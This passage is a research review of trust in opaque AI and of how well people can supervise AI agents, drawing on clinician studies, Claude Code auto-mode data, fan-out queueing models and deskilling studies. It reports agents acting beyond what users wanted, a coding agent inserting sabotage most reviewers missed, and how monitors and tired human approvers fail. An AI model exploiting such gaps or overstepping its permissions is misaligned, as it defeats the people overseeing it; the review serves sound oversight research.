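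This is progress because the probe can detect an influence that the written reasons omit. However, the researchers knew which influence they were looking for and had examples to train the probe on. A pharmacist would want to know whether anything other than the stated reasons had influenced the dose, which is much harder to determine. In October 2026 researchers were still proposing new ways to detect unfaithful reasoning from a model's internal computation, as in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026). AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

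So far the evidence for probes comes from researchers testing models. No published experiment seems to have shown that a probe helped an operator make better decisions. A hospital that rents a model over the internet usually can't see the model's internal activity, so the vendor would have to run the probe and pass on the result, giving the pharmacist another score to interpret.

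## Does opaque behaviour reduce trust and adoption in high-stakes work?

In experiments, opacity doesn't consistently reduce trust or use. Explanations raise trust in some experiments and lower it in others, and people have sometimes followed an opaque system more readily than one they understood. When researchers ask clinicians, however, they mostly agree with the common argument that professionals won't trust or use a system whose workings they can't see, at least where mistakes have serious consequences.

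Most studies vary only part of a system's transparency, by adding or removing the reason for a recommendation or a description of the method behind it.

### What clinicians say they want

Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians, mostly from intensive care units and emergency departments, at one American health system. Seventy-nine percent agreed that understanding how AI produces its output increases their trust (95% interval 67 to 88 percent), and all 57 rated transparency as important or very important. The clinicians could easily endorse transparency because they did not have to give anything up for it.

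The same clinicians rated six factors that matter when a hospital introduces an AI tool. They scored not disrupting their work highest (4.47 out of 5), followed by good outcomes for patients (4.35). Transparency wasn't one of the six, so we don't know where they would have ranked it. Of the 22 who had used AI in their clinical work, 12 named insufficient training as a barrier to adoption, 12 named lack of trust in the recommendations, and 7 named disruption to their work. The lack of trust could come from opacity or equally from doubts about accuracy, since only 47 percent of all respondents agreed that AI gives reliable insights.

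Trust also depended on the patient's condition, with 75 percent willing to trust AI for a stable patient on a ward but only 44 percent for a critically ill patient in intensive care. A system can be equally opaque in both cases, so opacity alone doesn't explain the difference, although people may mind opacity more when a mistake could kill someone.

Some clinicians want reasons only in certain cases. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed 16 HIV clinicians and support staff a mock-up of a tool that rates the risk of a patient's treatment failing. They report that participants wanted more explanation when the tool's rating differed from their own judgement. One participant would open the explanation if the tool rated a patient as high risk and they would have said moderate, but probably not if the two agreed. Wu and colleagues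 quote only this participant on the point, so the view may be less common than their summary suggests. Others wanted to know how much each factor contributed so that they could act on it. For example, if homelessness accounted for much of the risk, a social worker could look for housing.

Reading the agent's reasons only after a disagreement would save the pharmacist time, but it would not catch a mistake that both of them make. If neither has information about the dialysis, they will probably agree on the dose, and nobody will open the explanation that lists the missing records.

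Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 intensive care doctors and nurses in Australia for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. The clinicians valued explanations most when a tool was new, a case was complex or the user was inexperienced. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter less as people learn from experience whether the tool is right. Six of the 14 trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One nurse said they would take an alarm seriously even if the explanation was "not that great", because finding the cause is the staff's job anyway.

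The researchers also showed the clinicians pairs of conflicting explanations for the same alert. The conflicts bothered them little as long as the alert was right. Every alert in the exercise was right, so it can't show how they would react to a wrong one. The task also mattered to one senior doctor, who would let such a tool list which patients to see first but wouldn't trust it to choose a drug or a dose, which is what the hospital's agent does.

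### What happened to trust when researchers added explanations

The review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) found ten studies, published by March 2023, that tested whether explanations change clinicians' trust. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 participants each, ten of which measured how explanations affect trust or similar attitudes. The two reviews cover overlapping periods and may share some studies.

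| Effect of explanations on trust | Rosenbacke and colleagues | Jackson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raised it | 5 studies | 4 studies |
| No significant effect | 3 studies | 3 studies |
| Lowered it | none | 3 studies |
| Raised or lowered it, depending on the explanation | 2 studies | no separate count |

Explanations raised trust in only about half of these studies, whereas they should have done so fairly reliably if opacity were the main reason for distrust. Even that share may overstate their effect. Rosenbacke and colleagues judged every study in their review to have at least a moderate risk of bias, and some of the five positive results, much like the acute-care survey, rest on clinicians' own opinions about explanations. In the largest, researchers asked 295 doctors in Taiwan whether explanations increased their trust. In another, 70 percent of participants agreed that explanations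 had increased theirs.

Lower trust isn't necessarily bad. In two of the three studies where Jackson and colleagues report a fall in trust, the AI had been explaining wrong advice, so the clinicians had good reason to trust it less. More worryingly, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice in three studies. In an experiment published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues similarly found that explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased model.

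Two studies of doctors and pharmacists by Naiseh and colleagues are the closest to the hospital example, and they supplied both mixed results in the review by Rosenbacke and colleagues. In one, 41 practitioners considered chemotherapy prescriptions with several kinds of explanation. They were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with an explanation, but no better at spotting the wrong ones. Several said they would be reluctant to use the tool because some of its explanations took so much effort to follow. In the other, practitioners skipped explanations they found long, redundant or irrelevant, or read them only to confirm what they already thought. An explanation can therefore discourage adoption if people have to work through it before they can do their job.

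Only two of the 45 studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues took place in real clinics. The rest were surveys and simulations, which can measure trust or agreement at the time of the study but can't show whether a ward would still use the tool a year later.

### When people relied more on a system they couldn't follow

In a field experiment at Tapestry, the fashion company that owns Coach and Kate Spade, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) compared an opaque system with one that people could follow. Their paper, *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*, studied employees who decide how many of each product to send to each store. According to Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, employees received advice from a simple model, a weighted average of the previous three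 weeks' sales, for half of the decisions. For the other half, they received advice from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays, and was much harder to follow.

When employees felt very uncertain, they accepted the opaque model's advice more often than the simple model's, and they made better decisions with it. The two models performed about equally well, so the difference came from how people used the advice. Employees who overruled the simple model ran out of stock more often and sold less.

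To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees, including managers and developers. When the simple model recommended something surprising, employees thought they could see where it had gone wrong, made up an explanation and overruled it. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting". Employees couldn't troubleshoot the opaque model in this way. They also knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it, which reassured them when they were unsure.

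The experiment shows that people will follow a system they don't understand if someone they respect has checked it. It doesn't show that hiding the reasons increases use, because the opaque model also had the colleagues' backing, and the researchers attribute the higher acceptance to the combination. A bad decision risked unsold handbags rather than harm to patients, so a pharmacist might want more than a colleague's word.

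In *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021) isolated the effect of knowing how an algorithm works. They had built a tool that helps an equipment manufacturer decide which spare parts to stock. The company explained the tool to its planners because it expected them to follow the tool's recommendations more often. The planners said they appreciated the explanation, but it was unclear whether it led them to follow the recommendations more.

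The researchers therefore asked a class of 450 students whether they would want to know how an algorithm reached its advice, and 94.9 percent said they would. The class then did a similar stocking exercise, choosing parts under a weight limit, and everyone received the same correct advice. Half also learned the method, which was to keep adding the part with the most value for its weight until the limit was reached. Those students followed the advice less often than the students who had not learned the method.

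In the main experiment, 509 people recruited online forecast demand for ten products, saw an algorithm's forecast for each, and could then revise their own. Everyone saw identical forecasts, and only the description of the algorithm differed. The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (initial forecast − final forecast) ÷ (initial forecast − algorithm's forecast)

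A pharmacist who first thinks of 400 milligrams, sees that the agent recommends 200 and settles on 300 has given the advice a weight of 0.5, or 50 percent. The results were:

| What people learned about the algorithm | How well they felt they understood it (1 to 7) | Weight on advice | Average error of final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.65 | 49.3% | 111 units |
| It takes the average of the last ten periods | 6.36 | 36.5% | 135 units |
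| It is a neural network, with its calculations explained | 4.64 | 55.6% | 107 units |

People used the average least, even though they understood it best. This made their forecasts less accurate, because the algorithm's own forecasts were off by only 66 units. People gave the advice less weight if they thought the method was too simple for the task, but not if they thought it was too complex. Revealing the neural network made people rely on the advice slightly more, but the difference in accuracy between them and the group told nothing could be due to chance.

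The effect of transparency therefore depends on what it reveals. For a routine antibiotic order, an honest explanation might be that the agent looked up the dose in a published table. Pharmacists use the same table, so they would probably respect that method more than the online participants respected an average. But staff at a hospital that had paid for advanced AI might be less impressed once they saw how it worked.

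### Choosing not to see the reasons

People may also leave an explanation unopened when it is free and takes one click to open. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), the Harvard economist Chan asked 2,512 participants (a figure from Rand's *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough*, 2026) to act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans to pairs of unemployed applicants. An AI had rated one applicant in each pair as low risk and the other as high risk. Participants could follow the AI or approve both loans. Some earned a larger bonus if the loans were repaid, while others were paid the same regardless of repayment.

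In *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, about 80 percent of participants chose to see an AI's risk ratings of borrowers, but only about 45 percent chose to see the explanation when they could. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager to see the ratings but more likely to avoid the explanations. In a version that drew attention to fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely than other participants to skip the explanation. The gap almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the borrowers' race and gender.

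They apparently avoided the explanation because of what it might reveal, not because of the extra reading. When it showed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to overrule the AI. Opacity let those who avoided the explanation use a profitable prediction without learning what it was based on. A pharmacist with a bonus for clearing the queue would have a similar reason to avoid an AI's explanations.

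A second experiment removed the moral conflict. An AI rated a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate, and they offered 25.6 percent less for the explanation. The new information should have made the explanation more valuable, because it could now reveal that the AI's warning was based on a misunderstanding. Offers rose only when the researchers guided participants through this logic, in which case they rose by 23.7 percent.

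The pharmacist who knows about the dialysis may likewise feel they know enough not to need the list of records the agent consulted. If the hospital dropped the explanations that staff rarely opened, it could remove the information that would have exposed a wrong dose.

### What keeps useful tools out of use

Opacity is one of several complaints about AI in medicine. *Artificial intelligence in primary care* (Chan, Kirubaharan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 studies and reports, most of them about family doctors and other primary-care staff. Clinicians were sceptical of tools that didn't explain themselves, but they also complained about software that didn't connect to their patient records, a lack of training, unclear legal liability and high costs. They were more willing to adopt tools that fitted their existing work, left the decision to them and had evidence of benefit. Involving clinicians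 in the design also helped. The review didn't assess the quality of the studies, many of which were interviews, so it is stronger evidence of what the obstacles are than of which matter most.

A lack of validation, meaning evidence that the tool works, ideally on the hospital's own patients, explains the experiments better than opacity does. The Tapestry employees followed a model they couldn't inspect because colleagues had tested it, and the Australian clinicians cared more about whether an alert was right than about the reason for it. One study in the review by Jackson and colleagues found that telling clinicians how well an AI performed increased their trust. Reasons matter most at the start because clinicians have almost nothing else by which to judge a tool with no track record.

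Clinicians consistently raise workflow problems across studies, but the evidence is largely self-reported. Unlike opacity, these problems can explain why a hospital might leave a tool unused even though its staff trust it. If a pharmacist has to open a second program and retype the patient's details, neither a good explanation nor a good record will save enough time to make up for the extra work.

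These causes also affect one another. If the hospital can't tell which records an agent uses, it can't be sure that a good result on the surgical ward will carry over to the kidney ward, where many patients are on dialysis. Opacity then slows adoption by making the agent harder to validate, even if individual pharmacists don't mind the opacity.

On present evidence, opacity is probably a real but secondary obstacle, which matters most before people have seen a system work. This is a judgement across very different studies, because none of them tested the main explanations against each other. A hospital could do so by dividing its wards into four groups:

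| | No track record shown | Monthly report of how often the agent's doses were right |
|---|---|---|
| **Dose only** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **Dose with reasons** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

After six months, the hospital would compare how often pharmacists in each group still consulted the agent. If Group 2 used it nearly as much as Group 4, and Group 3 little more than Group 1, the missing record would be the larger problem. If the results for Groups 2 and 3 were swapped, opacity would be the larger problem. If all four groups hardly used the agent, the hospital should look at the workflow. Before such a trial, the hospital could let pharmacists run the agent alongside their normal work without relying on it. One of the HIV clinicians, who was "inherently distrustful of AI", named this as a condition for accepting such a tool.

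### When more use makes the results worse

Vendors and managers often treat adoption as the goal, but whether it helps depends on the agent. Suppose pharmacists either follow the agent's dose or ignore it, without picking out the cases where it is wrong. Then:

change in right doses = change in use × (agent's accuracy − pharmacists' accuracy)

If pharmacists get 90 doses in 100 right and the agent gets 95, persuading them to follow it for 80 percent of orders instead of 50 percent adds 1.5 correct doses per 100. If the agent gets only 80 right, the same increase results in 3 fewer. An explanation that merely sounds good could produce either result. An explanation can improve on these results only if it helps pharmacists recognise when to follow the agent.

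In one experiment, written reasons increased use of the AI's recommendations without that improvement. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, had 228 people screen 48 early-stage proposals. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendations, and others saw the recommendations with a written rationale. An earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), describes the participants as 72 experts and 156 community screeners, and the proposals as entries in a global health equity competition.

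People who saw the AI's recommendations, with or without rationales, did better than people who worked alone. Adding rationales made people follow the AI more often but did not improve their decisions, so a company that measured only how often people followed the AI would have counted the rationales as a success. People agreed most with rationales that were persuasive and consistent across the criteria, and seem to have taken a coherent story as a sign of a correct answer. There was also some evidence that the rationales led them to reject more of the unusual proposals with high potential.

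For this reason, Jackson and colleagues recommend aiming for "appropriate trust", in which clinicians accept only the advice that deserves it. In the hospital, a drop in overall use could even be good if it happened because pharmacists discovered that the agent was unreliable for dialysis patients.

### Little of this evidence is about agents that act

In all of these experiments, the software recommended and a person decided. The results therefore apply to versions (a) and (b) of the hospital agent, and provide little evidence about whether people would accept (d) or (e). Two surveys from 2026 covered delegation, but only in imagined situations and mostly for everyday tasks.

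Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people a set of everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for their children. Each person saw answers from three AI advisors, which the researchers matched to that person's values as measured by a questionnaire:

- One recommended the option that the person's values favoured, for reasons based on those values.
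- One recommended the same option for reasons that mattered less to the person.
- One used the person's own values to argue for the opposite option.

When choosing an advisor, people most often picked the one with the opposite recommendation, in 40 percent of cases. They seem to have wanted a challenge they could take seriously. The researchers then described new tasks, including replying to a hostile comment and screening job candidates, and let people refuse all three advisors. People refused all three in 12 percent of cases when the advisor would only give advice, 27 percent when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38 percent when it would act for them.

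People faced the same tasks and knew the same amount about the advisors whether they were consulting them or letting them act. The gap of 26 percentage points (95% interval 20 to 32) therefore suggests that handing over control puts people off even when they know how an advisor tends to reason. Visibility may still play some part, since people who consult an advisor expect to see its answer before anything happens. When people did let an advisor act, they showed no clear preference for one that shared their reasons, so understanding and even agreeing with an agent's reasoning may not be enough to make people delegate to it.

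In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each rated nine tasks from a list of 45 that ranged from booking travel to interpreting symptoms. People wanted to hand over more of a task if they trusted the agent, wanted it to take the lead, had already used AI for that task or expected to save money. They wanted to hand over less if they feared life would become less fulfilling. They were also less willing to delegate physical and mental health tasks than travel or communication tasks.

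The survey didn't measure how well people understood the agent, so it can't show whether opacity discouraged them. Those who wanted at least some automation described in their own words how the AI should do the task. Only 3.3 percent of their answers included a request for reasons, sources or confirmation that the AI had done the work, while 8.8 percent included one for approval, review or the final say. Nearly everyone wants transparency when a questionnaire offers it, but few people bring it up themselves. They may still care about it without thinking to mention it, particularly in high-stakes tasks such as dosing a patient.

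In the bargaining game, where an agent really did act, players preferred the Advisor to the Delegate. That fits the surveys, but the players had only coloured chips at stake. For high-stakes work, the best example is still Auto GCAS, the fighter-jet system that test pilots trusted mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots also knew in advance what it would do and roughly when, which a pharmacist can't know about a language-model agent. Predictable behaviour might do more than explanations to make people accept an agent that acts, but this would need testing with real agents and real consequences.

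## How much can one person check?

Once people let an agent act, someone has to check what it does. Most of the evidence on how much one person can check comes from programming, where an agent may ask its user for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on most plans. In this mode another AI model checks the riskier actions and allows or blocks each one. Anthropic's main evidence for the change is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

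The testers did coding work in an environment built only for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6 percent), while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

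People stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. A pharmacist who clears 200 orders an hour would reach the fiftieth in 15 minutes.

Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people refused only 6 that the check allowed. The rest of the results follow from these figures:

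| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the check and a tester would have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943. The testers caught about 15 percent of the commands that the check blocked but only 5 percent of those it missed.

Anthropic was defending a product change, and the experiment has limits that matter for other workplaces. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it was damaged. Each tester saw only one altered prompt, so the fall from 17 to 5 percent comes from comparing different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused, which matters because a tester who refused everything would have caught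 every dangerous command.

Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives some of the missing figures for the check. The check blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff, but it missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. The 52 cases included actions that employees had refused at the time, so people working on their own projects do catch some of these actions.

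Anthropic described auto mode as "arguably a regression" for users who review every action carefully. The August article still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. The results therefore support replacing hurried approvals with an automated check, but they don't show that careful review is useless.

The programmer Simon Willison takes a similar view in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a comment on Anthropic's article. He accepts that people tire of confirming actions but points out that the check still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

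Anthropic also looked at sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions as containing a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### Why rare dangers get through

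Suppose an agent asks for approval 1,000 times and five of the requests are dangerous. A person who catches 13.6 percent of dangerous requests will stop 0.68 of them on average, and has a 48 percent chance of stopping none. In long sessions, where the catch rate is 5 percent, the average falls to 0.25 and the chance of stopping none rises to 77 percent. A check that catches 89 percent stops about 4.5 of the five, and lets through one dangerous request in roughly every 2,000 requests.

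In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Like the hospital pharmacists' 99 percent, this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Together with the experiment, though, it suggests that most refusals have little to do with danger.

People do much better when they expect trouble. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, describes a browser game in which players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. Over some 409,000 decisions, the average player stopped about two thirds of the threats. About 34 percent of the commands were threats, and the players knew their task was to find them. In real work, a programmer may approve hundreds of harmless commands in a row and, with each one, see less reason to read the next.

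The game's developer says it is not an academic study, but the results suggest which dangers people miss. Players missed only 11.7 percent of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer, but 64.7 percent of the cases in which the agent ran a script called "analyze". The name sounds harmless, but players could see in the log just above the prompt that the script would send data to an outside server.

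Players also refused many safe commands. For example, 45 percent blocked the deletion of a folder that programmers routinely delete and rebuild. While 35 percent of players caught every threat, only 21 percent did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands.

Users who get too many approval prompts find ways to avoid them. By June 2026, about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let certain commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. A company that adds approval prompts to make an agent safer may therefore end up with less review.

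### Do people check larger decisions better?

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39 percent of these plans, but only 3 percent of individual permission requests.

People are likely to scrutinize a plan more closely than a single command, because they usually know what they want done and can compare the plan with their intentions. Judging a command may require knowing what is in several files. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. This suggests that they have more opinions about planning than about execution. There are also fewer plans than commands, so people have more time for each plan.

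But the 39 percent figure doesn't prove that people catch more dangers in plans, because approval rates don't show why people reject something. Someone may reject a plan because they have changed their mind or prefer another design. Plans may also be wrong more often than individual commands, in which case people would reject more of them even if they checked both equally well.

Reviewers can also miss a bad step in a plan that looks good. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (unused copies of a project). The agent set out to delete copies on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. A plan such as "list the old branches, then delete them" would have looked fine to most reviewers.

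To test whether people review larger decisions better, researchers would need to plant the same danger in a plan for some people and in a single command for others, then compare how many in each group noticed it. They would also need to count the sound plans that people rejected.

### What experienced users do

People change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers a study that Anthropic published in February 2026. In that study, new users of Claude Code let it work without any manual approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

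Anthropic interprets this as a change in users' strategy. A new user who approves each step has little reason to interrupt, because the agent already stops for approval. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something seems wrong. This resembles the move from version (c) of the hospital agent to (d) or (e).

The higher interruption rate is mildly reassuring because it means experienced users haven't stopped watching, but it doesn't show that they catch more mistakes. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 percent), but 17 percent of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who dislike the agent may also give up before their 750th session, leaving a group that was more comfortable with it from the start.

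People also oversaw a smaller share of the agent's actions in complex tasks. On Anthropic's programming interface, which companies use to build their own agents, some form of human oversight covered 87 percent of the actions in simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 percent in complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks involve more actions, so checking all of them takes longer, but they also give the agent more opportunities to go wrong.

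### How many agents can one person supervise?

A person who doesn't have to approve each step can run several agents at once. Robotics researchers had already worked out a limit on how many, which Olsen and Goodrich call "fan-out" in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. Fan-out is the number of robots one person can operate effectively. It depends on how long a robot can work acceptably without attention and how long the person needs to get it going again.

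Suppose an agent works for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of someone's time. It takes up 3 minutes in every 15, or a fifth of the person's attention, so the person can supervise at most five such agents. In general:

fan-out = (unattended time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

This is an upper limit, because five agents would keep the person busy only if they took perfect turns. In practice two agents will sometimes need help at once, and one of them has to wait. Suppose both times vary randomly around the same averages of 12 and 3 minutes. A standard queueing formula then gives these results:

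| Agents | How much of the time the person is busy | Average wait for attention | Agents working at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 1.4 minutes | 2.2 |
| 4 | 69% | 2.4 minutes | 2.8 |
| 5 | 80% | 3.7 minutes | 3.2 |
| 8 | 97% | 9.8 minutes | 3.9 |

Going from five agents to eight adds less than one working agent. The average number at work can never exceed four, however many the person starts, and the rest wait in line.

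Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. By that standard, four agents is about the limit for one person in this example.

The person also has to remember what each agent was doing. If this takes one minute per visit, the interaction time rises from 3 minutes to 4, and the simple formula gives four agents instead of five. With random timing, three agents keep the person busy 65 percent of the time and four agents 79 percent, so the practical limit falls to three. Olsen and Goodrich think recovering the context is probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. Recovering it also gets harder with more robots, because the person has been away from each one for longer and has more of them to keep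 track of.

#### Problems that nobody notices

Even this calculation assumes that the person knows at once when an agent needs help. Cummings and Mitchell tested what happens when they don't. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy targets, and had to change the drones' plans when something unexpected happened. The researchers measured three kinds of delay:

- Dealing with a drone's problem took 82 seconds on average.
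- Drones that had to wait while the person dealt with another drone waited 35 seconds.
- When a drone needed help and the person hadn't noticed, the delay averaged 264 seconds.

The last two delays keep a drone waiting without occupying the person, so Cummings and Mitchell added them to the formula:

fan-out = unattended time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the interaction time in the coding agent example is 4 minutes, including the minute for remembering, an average wait of 2 minutes in the queue would lower the limit from four agents to three. If problems also went unnoticed for 4 minutes on average, the limit would be 2.2, so the person could supervise only two agents.

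For the drones, including these delays lowered the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 percent, depending on how much the software helped. The reduction was smallest for the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the person stopped them within 30 seconds. This is a veto window, as in version (d) of the hospital agent. It saved time, but people still failed to notice when a drone needed a new plan.

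A less automated version, which warned of busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes, gave worse results. People became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones. Advice takes attention, so an operator who supervises several advisory agents could have the same problem. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

#### What the formula leaves out

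Fan-out makes careless supervision look efficient. If the person in the example spent 30 seconds on each agent instead of 3 minutes, the simple formula would give 25 agents. That is how many agents the person could keep running, but they can only supervise them properly if the interaction time is long enough for a real check.

A thorough check can take much longer than 3 minutes. In the study of 400,000 sessions, each instruction to Claude Code led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output on average. At an ordinary reading speed of 238 words a minute, reading that would take about ten minutes. If each agent works unattended for 12 minutes and its output takes 10 minutes to read, one person can check the work of at most two agents. More expert users got about 3,200 words per instruction, which would take over 13 minutes to read.

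Unattended time can also mislead. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that rapidly approaches its target but is heading into a dead end. It looks effective until it has to turn back. Similarly, a coding agent that misunderstands its task in the first minute may work for two hours without asking for help. An operator who counted those two hours as unattended time would conclude that the agent needs little supervision, when it needed help almost immediately.

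### Measurements with coding agents

Programmers who run several agents at once have so far reported numbers close to those in the example. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 researchers and developers who regularly worked this way. Eight of them usually ran three sessions at a time, and most ran between two and four. Their maximum was generally between three and eight, although one person split small, separate jobs across 20 sessions.

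All 14 people found that coordinating and monitoring the agents took effort. They often discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer to a question they hadn't seen. One person would concentrate on one window, then return to another and be unable to remember what they had told the agent there. Cummings and Mitchell measured the same delays with drones.

Long and colleagues then built a tool to reduce these delays. It identifies which tasks can run at the same time, keeps a short record of each session and shows all the agents on one screen, with a signal when one needs attention. Sixteen developers each worked on two small projects for up to 20 minutes, one with the tool and one without.

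| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once (average) | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Developers who finished all six tasks | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Agents they would feel comfortable supervising in future | 2.6 | 4.0 |

The tool let people supervise about one more agent and complete tasks 63 percent faster. But it didn't significantly increase their sense of control or of having successfully redirected the agents when they stepped in. The developers didn't have to review the code, so the study measured how many agents people can keep busy. The number whose work they can properly check is probably lower. Fifteen of the 16 developers were fairly new to running several agents, and more practice might raise the figures.

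Checking the code is the harder part. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94 percent missed sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitor warned them, 56 percent accepted the malicious code.

Many organisations seem to keep agents under close human supervision for now. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 systems in use across 26 fields, in which 68 percent run for at most ten steps before someone intervenes and 74 percent rely mainly on people to evaluate the work.

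The amount of checking needed also depends on more than an agent's accuracy. The same paper describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of the first system's work but 29.6 percent of the second's, presumably because the second system's mistakes were easier to single out. At 500 tasks a day, the difference is 48 reviews.

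### What happens to the skill of the person checking

All of these calculations treat the person's skill as fixed, but Bainbridge's "irony of automation" implies that it will decline as the agent takes over the ordinary work.

Expertise seems to help when a session runs into trouble. In the study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic had an AI model rate each user's expertise in the task. Experts still reached a verified success in 15 percent of troubled sessions, compared with 4 percent for novices. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19 percent of troubled sessions, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. The model rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so some of the link between expertise and success may come from how expertise was measured.

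The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system to point out growths in the bowel. They compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after, using only examinations done without AI in both periods. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 percent of 795 patients to 22.4 percent of 648, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

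Bainbridge would have predicted this, but the study didn't randomise doctors' exposure to AI. The clinics were also much busier afterwards, with 1,382 examinations in total compared with 795 before. Even when the doctors used the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, less than they had found before without it. Either the loss of skill affected those examinations too, or something else had changed, such as the workload or the mix of patients. The result is a serious warning, but the true loss could be smaller than 6 points.

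In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people acquire a skill in the first place when they can use AI. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, the AI group scored 50 percent on average and the others 67 percent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to supervise an agent. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

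People who asked the assistant to explain things did better in the quiz than people who had it write the code for them. Participants chose how to use it, though, so the more curious programmers may have learned more anyway. They also took the quiz straight after the tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the gap would last.

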